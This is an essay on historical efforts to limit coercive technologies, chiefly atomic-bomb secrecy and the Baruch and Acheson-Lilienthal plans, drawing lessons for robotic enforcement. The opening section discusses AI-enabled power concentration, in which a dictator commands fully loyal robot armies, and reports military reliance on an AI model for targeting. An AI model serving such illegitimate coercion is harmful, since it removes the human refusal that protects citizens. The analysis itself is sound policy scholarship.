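# Early attempts to limit powerful coercive technologies, and their lessons for robotic enforcement

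## What counts as a window for limiting a technology

Governments have sometimes tried to limit a weapon, or a means of watching and controlling people, before armies and police forces came to rely on it. In 1946 the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international body. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before these became standard equipment. More recently, some American cities have restricted their own police's use of facial recognition and robots. All of these are coercive technologies, meaning they let their holder force others to obey through violence, the threat of violence or surveillance.

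Whether any of these limits came early depends on what one counts as the arrival of a technology. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the 1946 proposal, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations ten months after Hiroshima and three years before a second country tested a bomb, so one can fairly call it late or early. What one counts as arrival also determines how much time remains to limit robots that could do the work of soldiers and police.

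### Why robots raise the question

Robotic enforcement is the use of robots and AI to do the coercive work of soldiers and police with few or no people. It matters because rulers have always needed others to do this work, and people can refuse. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

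*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways an army or police force can check a government. It can overthrow the government or stand by while others do, and it can refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or one soldier at a time. Automation weakens both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which a dictator builds an army and police force of drones and robots designed for total loyalty and uses them to suppress uprisings.

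One objection is that people still have to build, program and repair the machines. Roger Berkowitz addressed this in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay on the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Arendt had argued in *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. Berkowitz granted that no tyrant is fully autonomous, but argued that an electrician in a violent state can justify the job far more easily than someone who arrests and kills dissenters. He seems right about motive, but the need for technicians remains a smaller check, because robots that need charging and repair will eventually stop working if the technicians do.

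One could also try to build the refusal into the machine. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that the constitution does not govern the models it supplies to the US military.

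Police robots today are far from replacing human guards. The Chinese city of Hangzhou put fifteen humanoid robots on traffic duty on 1 May 2026. They direct pedestrians and spot violations, but they only record offences and forward the files to a centre, where a human decides what to do. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, noted that this keeps the deployment within Chinese policing law, which gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment. Police in Łódź, Poland, have acquired a remote-controlled robot dog that enters dangerous places ahead of officers, in a support role only, according to Enikos' *Πολωνία* (2026), a Greek news report. In the United States, the newsroom Proof News counted at least 21 security-robot systems in use at some point over the past decade, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards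 and cops* (2026). The US Department of Homeland Security has reportedly met makers of humanoid robots to discuss patrolling the Mexican border, though Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, described any contracts as still some way off.

### The window and its six thresholds

From here on, "the window" means the time after informed people foresee a technology and before its users have deployed it so widely that it is hard to limit.

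The idea of a window owes something to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who in 1980 described what others now call the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the consequences are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it, scale it up and work it into social and economic life.

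Part of this dilemma does not apply to weapons, because they are designed to do harm, whereas a pesticide's harms may surprise its makers. Physicists knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city before one had done so. The dilemma is sharper for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and coercive uses. An observer can't learn much about what a police force will do with later robots from seeing a robot dog look for explosives.

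Between the two ends of the window lie several points at which one might say that a technology has arrived. Six are worth keeping apart:

1. Credible idea: people who know the field have technical grounds for thinking that someone can build it.
2. Working demonstration: a device does the job, in a test or a trial.
3. First possession: an army, police force or agency holds a version it could use.
4. Possession by a rival: an adversary holds one too.
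5. Routine deployment: the technology is in ordinary service, beyond tests and isolated uses.
6. Dependence: institutions rely on it so much that giving it up would be costly to them.

The window for limiting a technology opens when the idea for it becomes credible. It closes somewhere between routine deployment and dependence, though no formula gives the exact point. The thresholds don't always come in this order, and they can fall close together. A company that sells robots on the open market can supply two rival states in the same month, whereas in the first decades of atomic energy states funded and controlled the work themselves.

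The credible idea is the least reliable of the six starting points, because people can be right about a technology and badly wrong about when it will arrive. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, the earlier version of her essay, repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" "within a very few years". More than half a century later, human soldiers still fight wars. Anyone who dated the window from 1969 would have found little to limit for decades, and might reasonably have stopped looking.

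Dependence is hard to date for a different reason, because it builds up through many small decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the process for AI. Once automated operations set the pace, a military needs more automation to keep up, and eventually removing the AI would itself endanger the country. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* gives a possible example. It cites accounts that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, kept using Claude to identify targets during the 2026 strikes on Iran. The government had already banned the model, but it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. This is evidence of dependence during a war, but it does not show whether the military could have replaced the model over a year or two of planning.

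The example also makes it harder to say where robotic enforcement now stands, because its parts have reached different thresholds. Software that helps choose targets may be near the threshold of dependence, while humanoid police are in small-scale service without coercive powers. In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot when they used one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper, though officers made that decision, as Har and Lauer recalled in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022). A force that coerces a population with few or no human enforcers is still only a credible idea.

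### The atomic bomb, by the calendar

The atomic bomb has the clearest dates of any case, so it best shows how much the choice of thresholds matters. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. The later dates below come from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy.

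| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fission found, December 1938 | First test, 16 July 1945 | 6 years 7 months |
| First test | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| First test | Baruch's speech, 14 June 1946 | 11 months |
| Baruch's speech | Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | 3 years 2½ months |
| First test | Soviet test | 4 years 1½ months |
| Fission found | Soviet test | 10 years 8 months |

The same dates give a window of a different length depending on which event marks its end. If the window runs from the credible idea to the working demonstration, it lasted about six and a half years, and Baruch missed it by eleven months. If it runs until a rival possesses the technology, it lasted more than ten years, and Baruch spoke with about 30 per cent of it left.

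The window arguably opened slightly later than the discovery of fission. Zaidi and Dafoe date scientists' general awareness that a bomb was theoretically possible to the start of the Second World War, which moves the credible idea to some point in 1939 and shortens the longer intervals by a few months. Secrecy matters more, because only people inside the bomb programmes and the few leaders they could reach were able to use most of the years before the first test. For the public and nearly all legislators, the time to act before a rival had the bomb began with the news of Hiroshima and lasted four years and three weeks.

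Routine deployment has no single date. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. By the definition above, the window was still open when Baruch spoke, because a few bombs in one country are not wide deployment. It closed sometime in the following decade.

Officials at the time had to guess how soon other countries could catch up with the United States, and their guesses differed widely. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that it could happen within four years. In May 1945 General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, claimed that the Soviet Union would need twenty. A government that accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry, and Zaidi and Dafoe credit him with persuading President Truman, among others, that a Soviet bomb was many years off.

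The limits on atomic and biological weapons were early relative to later thresholds, but late measured from when the weapons became a credible idea or when a state first had them. The Baruch Plan and the Atomic Energy Act came after the United States had used the bomb on two cities, but before the Soviet Union had one. The Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put American atomic work under a civilian commission. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came after states had built stockpiles, but before they depended on them.

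### Whom a limit binds, and what counts as success

Some limits are meant to restrain rivals. A state accepts one because its adversaries will accept the same restriction, so it needs a bargain and usually some verification that the other parties are complying. Other limits bind a government's own forces and need no foreign consent. A legislature or city council can pass one alone, but its successors can repeal it just as freely. When the aim is to restrain rivals, the threshold to watch is a rival's possession of the weapon, because bargaining changes once both sides have it. Possession by a rival matters much less for a government restraining its own police than dependence, the point at which the police can plausibly say they cannot do their job without the technology.

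Robotic enforcement calls for both sorts of limit, and the two can overlap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that the best arms control might have each nation insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Its example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alert of incoming missiles to be a false alarm. The paper treats this as disobedience in a system built for protocol. Americans benefited from his freedom to doubt his instruments. A treaty that preserved such freedom in armies might also preserve some of the refusals that protect citizens from their own rulers, but only if it included police and internal troops, which arms control usually doesn't cover.

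"Success" can also mean three different things. A limit can be adopted, meaning that a state or group of states makes it binding; obeyed, meaning that those it binds comply; and lasting, meaning that it still holds after the technology has improved and the people who agreed to it have left office. The Baruch Plan was never adopted. The ban on biological weapons is still in force, but the Soviet Union joined it and secretly broke it. The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons had a term of only five years. A limit that states obeyed despite a real temptation to break it deserves more weight than a limit on a weapon nobody much wanted.

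The table places the cases on the thresholds. "Rivals" covers mutual limits, which bind the proposing state as well.

| Attempt | Aimed at | Threshold already crossed | Threshold still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Rivals | Credible idea | Working demonstration, until July 1945 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rivals | First possession, and use in war | Possession by a rival |
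| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Own forces | First possession, and use in war | Dependence |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rivals | Possession by rivals, with stockpiles | Dependence |
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Rivals | Working demonstration | Routine deployment |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Rivals | Working demonstration | Routine deployment |
| City bans on police facial recognition, from 2019 | Own forces | Routine deployment in other police forces | Dependence |
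| San Francisco's votes on lethal police robots, 2022 | Own forces | First use, in Dallas | Routine deployment |

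## Foresight without limits: warnings about the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Physicists began warning about the atomic bomb six years before anyone built one. Some of them worked at the centre of the project to build it, and one warned Churchill and Roosevelt in person. Yet when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, it had not discussed international control of the weapon with the Soviet Union.

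A person can foresee that a weapon is possible, when it will arrive, or what it will do to politics, without foreseeing the others. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory, as the philosopher Ord (2022) recalls in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He overstated the task, but by 1944 he saw the political consequences more clearly than almost anyone in government. General Groves knew as well as anyone what it took to build a bomb, but he badly misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have one.

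In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, predicted that bomb production would start around the turn of 1945 and cost $400 million. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, and the project cost $2 billion. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told the researcher Katja Grace that Bush's nearly correct date was something of a coincidence, because the work did not go as he had planned.

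### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, correctly believed that an atomic bomb was possible before he had good grounds for it. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. He applied for a patent in 1934 and got the British government to keep it secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history of the campaign for secrecy, quotes his prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

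Szilard's colleagues paid little attention, with some reason. The patent depended on a nuclear reaction that no one had observed, and Wellerstein noted that Szilard planned to start looking for it at the wrong end of the periodic table. The bomb became a credible idea only with the discovery of fission, which Szilard heard about in New York in January 1939.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, because on average at least one of them has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. Szilard wanted to keep such results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

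In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same question. The letter did little good because he hedged so much, mainly explaining a cable he might send later. When weeks passed without one, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back.

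Over the next three weeks the campaign won over nearly everyone it needed. In Britain the physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold further papers. Bohr went along too, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them.

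Joliot refused on 7 April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. An American news release had made matters worse by wrongly implying that the Carnegie group had already announced the French result.

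On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Weart thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success". He may be right, but success might not have gained much time. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer had each independently seen the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

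Secrecy worked better once the war had started. In 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors, and a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so is suitable for building a reactor. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described how to make plutonium for a bomb. When two Berkeley physicists published part of the same method that June, protests about the publication helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen fission papers for the journals. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

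It is hard to say how much this slowed Germany. German scientists mismeasured carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's figure could have corrected their mistake. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists did publish an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Germans also worked out the plutonium route independently by July 1940. According to *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's case study of Szilard by the research institute MIRI, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

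Szilard's campaign was meant to keep an atomic bomb out of Hitler's hands, not to stop atomic bombs from existing. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to interest the American government in fission. The campaign's lasting result was a habit of secrecy. Wellerstein describes how control over secrecy passed gradually between 1939 and 1943 from physicists, who censored themselves, to civilian officials and then to the army. Szilard had helped to create a system that later made it very hard for him, or anyone else, to discuss what should be done with the bomb.

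### Bohr's case for approaching Stalin

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project when he reached England. Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, recounted Bohr's next steps in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin early, as an ally, while they still had a chance of changing how the Soviet government would see the matter.

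Bohr set out his reasoning in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which he later quoted at length in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the bomb would give whoever had it first only a temporary advantage but would create a permanent danger. He thought ordinary inspection could not prevent a secret race, so states would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another. No state would concede that much without a guarantee of common security in return, and states could find out whether the others were sincere only by asking what they would concede. Bohr therefore wanted the side with the lead to make the first offer, before it had finished the weapon. In March 1945 he added that a late offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

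Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described these ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and the President seemed interested. Encouraged, Bohr went to London in April. His meeting with Churchill went badly. Bohr, who was always hard to follow, could hardly speak, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had done nothing to prepare the Prime Minister. Szilard had proposed his secrecy pact to Cherwell, then Frederick Lindemann, in 1935. Roosevelt listened to Bohr at length in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

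In September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, and initialled a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the idea of informing the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted a private conversation with Stalin and no public announcement.

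Oppenheimer himself knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" that Bohr's proposal would work. Ord argues that little would have been lost by trying, because Soviet spies had been sending atomic secrets to Moscow since 1941, though he admits that this is clearer in hindsight. Bohr's case doesn't depend on the spying, because his March 1945 memorandum proposed asking each government only what it would do if the known physics led to a weapon. Asking this would not have revealed any bomb design, and even a refusal would have been useful to know about.

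### The Bush-Conant memorandum

Bush and his colleague James Conant independently reached similar views. On 22 September 1944, a few days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt summoned Bush to the White House without telling him why, and they discussed the post-war handling of the bomb with Cherwell present (Bush 1944, *Bush's Memo of Conference*). Three days later, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that the President seemed to have negotiated post-war atomic relations with Churchill without his American advisers, and had thought the matter "only part way through".

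At the end of the month the two men sent their own memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They argued that the American and British lead was temporary, because physicists everywhere had known the basic facts before the war. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international office, whose staff would have access to laboratories and military sites in every country. They could not debate any of this in public. According to Restricted Data (2012), Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, they instead worked openly on how to regulate biological warfare, as a trial run for what they would recommend for the bomb.

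Roosevelt had already initialled the opposite policy in the Hyde Park note. He showed the note to none of his advisers, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. After he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials could not find an authenticated copy. Secretary of War Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy to learn the note's exact terms. Churchill supplied it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

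### The Franck Report

As Germany's defeat approached, physicists who had been building the bomb at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago began to ask how their government would use it. A committee that included Szilard and was chaired by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, finished a report on 11 June 1945. The committee urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. *Case study* (Smith, 1976) explains that advocates of a demonstration feared the country would otherwise lose the moral authority it needed for international cooperation afterwards.

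Franck took the report to Washington, could not see Stimson, and left it with his office. Stimson may never have read it. He had set up the Interim Committee to consider the bomb's future, and four scientists who advised it, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, took up the question of a demonstration. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

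The advisers answered a narrower question than the one Franck's committee had raised. They considered whether a harmless explosion would make Japan surrender, while the committee cared about whether other countries would trust the United States after the war. The advisers did recommend that the government talk to its allies before using the bomb, which was closer to Franck's concern, and the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. At Potsdam the following month, President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, but they did not discuss how to control it.

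Szilard tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 68 Chicago colleagues signed. It never reached Truman. Military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, they called the petition a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed.

### How long would the monopoly last?

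The case for an early offer depended partly on how soon the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. Bush and Conant estimated four years and Groves estimated twenty, on different grounds. Franck's committee also made a forecast. The table compares all three forecasts with the Soviet test of August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time for the Soviet Union to catch up | Main ground | Compared with the actual test |
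|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Up to 4 years | The basic physics was widely known | 11 months too early |
| Groves | May 1945 | 20 years | Control of uranium ore, and a low opinion of Soviet industry | Nearly 16 years too late |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years after the first use or demonstration | Soviet physicists were capable, and so large a country would have uranium | Within a month, at the upper figure |

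Bush and Conant were estimating how fast a capable country could go, so an error of eleven months is small. Groves had some reason to rely on control of uranium ore, since Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply by the end of the war. But low-grade ore is common, and uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Spying is often credited with saving the Soviet programme another one or two years, which neither side of the argument could have measured at the time. Without that help, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still long before Groves expected it. By the end of the twenty years Groves had predicted, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs.

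The forecasts also suited the policies each forecaster favored. In April 1945 Groves argued, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, that a continued American lead would make peace more likely. That plan was much better if the lead would last decades. Bush and Conant wanted international control, which a short monopoly made urgent. In September 1945 Stimson got around the disagreement by telling Truman, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, that whether the Russians took four years or twenty to develop the bomb mattered less than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

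### Where early warning stopped being enough

The argument that early warning gives time to act depends on several conditions. Someone has to see the danger early and reach people with power. Those people have to understand the warning, be able to consult others about it, and prefer a limit to having the weapon themselves. Someone also needs the authority to agree to the limit on behalf of everyone it must bind.

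The early warnings reached the leaders. Szilard got a letter to Roosevelt, and Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill more than ten months before the first test. The problems began with how few people were consulted. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved atomic policy for a small group, and Bush told the scientists to leave policy alone. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about policy came from scientists, while the politicians spent very little time on it. There were good reasons to hide the project from Germany. But because so few people were allowed to discuss the question, Bohr had almost no one else to appeal to after Churchill and Roosevelt rejected his idea at Hyde Park.

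The war also gave the Allies a strong reason to want the bomb more than limits on it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote that the best answer to a German bomb would be a threat to reply with another. Given what they knew, they were right to worry. Germany did have a programme, though it never came close to a bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the work continued, now with Japan as the target. By then the cost of the project had also become a reason to use the bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

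Lack of authority was a problem from the start. In 1939 nobody could order a laboratory to keep quiet, so one refusal in Paris ended the pact. Five years later the Americans could not approach Stalin on their own, because the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb against a third country or telling one about it. Churchill could therefore have blocked Bohr's plan even if Roosevelt had stood by it. Bush and Conant had the knowledge but no standing. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, of 23 September 1944, Bush observed that they were not the President's normal advisers on post-war matters.

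The war seems the most important of these obstacles until May 1945. A wider debate in 1943 would probably still have ended with a decision to build the bomb first. That is much less clear for a debate after Germany's surrender, when the secrecy and the lack of anyone with authority to decide were bigger obstacles than the war.

### The case that the warnings bore fruit in 1946

Some of this foresight reached policy later. Stimson's September 1945 memorandum urged a direct approach to Russia on control, and his deputy, Robert Patterson, backed it in a memorandum to President Truman as Acting Secretary of War. Bush wrote to Truman the same month that the choice lay between a secret arms race and international collaboration. In January 1946, the State Department appointed Oppenheimer to a panel to work out what an international body should control. Bohr's memorandum of March 1945 had already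 described a standing committee of experts, international supervision of major technical enterprises, and peaceful atomic energy under safeguards. Scientists from the project also lobbied Congress over how to govern atomic energy within the United States.

So the warnings supplied ideas, and people who had been thinking about them since before most politicians knew the bomb existed. It is harder to credit the warnings with the United States making an offer at all, because Bush, Conant and Stimson had all come to favour control, and Hiroshima would have forced any government to consider the question. Bohr had added the timing, which his listeners did not accept. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr was unhappy with the panel's work in 1946, partly because it only called for action. "It was an action to make the bomb," he said.

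## International ownership: the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

The panel that Oppenheimer joined in January 1946 spent seven weeks working out what an international body should control. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other three members were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and at first expected to list alternatives without recommending one. By 16 March they had agreed on a single plan, published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, who chaired the committee that supervised the panel. That committee included Bush, Conant and Groves.

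The panel proposed that the United Nations create an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted such a proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan got a serious hearing because people feared the bomb, had just lived through a terrible war and were already building new international institutions. Scientists from the bomb project also campaigned for it.

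### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The panel unanimously rejected the simpler scheme it began with, which would have banned atomic bombs, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and sent inspectors to check compliance.

Inspection would have been difficult partly because peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A reactor that supplies power can also make plutonium, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. Every stage from the mine to the weapon would need watching. The panel cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The panel thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

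Inspectors would also fall behind new technology. They could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and few good scientists would want a career of trying to catch other people acting in bad faith. Countries would still be competing for uranium, and each would have a reason to cheat first because it would suspect the others of cheating.

Ownership would make the inspectors' job much easier. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". This avoided the problem of poor distinguishability, since inspectors would not have to tell a military mine from a civilian one. An Authority that ran reactors and did research would also attract able scientists, who would hear of new methods early. The panel expected to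 need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

### What the Authority would own

The panel called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore run all uranium mines, refineries and separation plants, and all reactors that made plutonium. It would also have the only laboratories studying atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

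Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build some power stations. These stations would burn fuel from the Authority's own plants, which would generate about as much power as the stations did. The panel accepted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

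A government could seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the panel conceded that no United Nations guard could stop a powerful host from doing so. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would warn the others and leave them with similar plants of their own. It was uncertain how much time the warning would give them. Baruch later estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

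The panel hoped to gain more time through denaturing, or mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element are chemically alike, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel but not, the panel thought, in any bomb people then knew how to build. If a government diverted the fuel from one power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

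The public took denaturing to be a stronger safeguard than it was, partly because secrecy rules kept the panel from explaining the details. Groves then convened twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, and the government released their statement on 9 April (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They thought it would take one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if a plant already existed. Some denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much weaker one. Denaturing could therefore only delay bomb-making, and the length of the delay depended on finding secret separation plants, the kind of inspection the panel had hoped to avoid.

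Later judgements of denaturing were harsher. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) found that nobody had yet shown it to work in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe say it is not technically possible.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was 75, rich and trusted by Congress, and he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His own team was mostly bankers. Lilienthal's panel and Acheson's committee declined to keep working under him, partly so that they could object publicly if they disagreed.

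Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities but made several other changes to the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal.

Baruch's biggest change to the panel's plan was to add punishment. Acheson and Conant had seen the plan mainly as a way to warn other countries of a violation, leaving them to decide how to respond. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for a list of offences, from owning a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

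Baruch wanted punishment to be automatic, which meant removing the veto on penalties. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch argued that no veto should protect a violator, because it could build a bomb while the Council debated. The Soviet Union believed the Council already favoured the United States, and without the veto it would have lost its main protection there. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Removing it would therefore have given the United States little extra security.

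He also gave way to mining companies. Executives told him that an international body could not manage their workers, and his own mining adviser, Fred Searls, doubted that it could manage every source of ore. Baruch therefore offered the Authority "dominion" over uranium, a deliberately loose word. According to a later American memorandum, the Authority would own all the uranium produced, while national mining went on under its control. This weakened the panel's best idea, that any mine outside the Authority would be proof of bad intent. If some of those mines were lawful, inspectors would again have to tell permitted mining from forbidden mining.

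Zaidi and Dafoe also list an early survey of Soviet uranium as a central element of the Baruch Plan. Baruch made a survey of world supplies one of the Authority's first tasks, but he inherited this from Lilienthal's panel, which had called control of raw materials the Authority's first job. The panel had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and Baruch put this step near the end of the process, once the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

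### Gromyko's counterproposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed to ban atomic bombs first and work out the controls afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey and control of uranium | Survey and control of uranium | Ban on making and using bombs |
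| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments are in force | Destroyed within three months |
| Mines | Authority runs them | National mining under the Authority's control | Left to states |
| Bomb-material plants | Authority runs them | Authority runs them | Left to states |
| Violations | Clear warning to other countries | Punishment with no veto | Punishment under each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

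Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to recommend ways to ensure that states complied. Wu quotes a judgement that his proposal was only a few principles, not a plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government put it forward for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, and never expected the United States to accept it. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in their separate parts.

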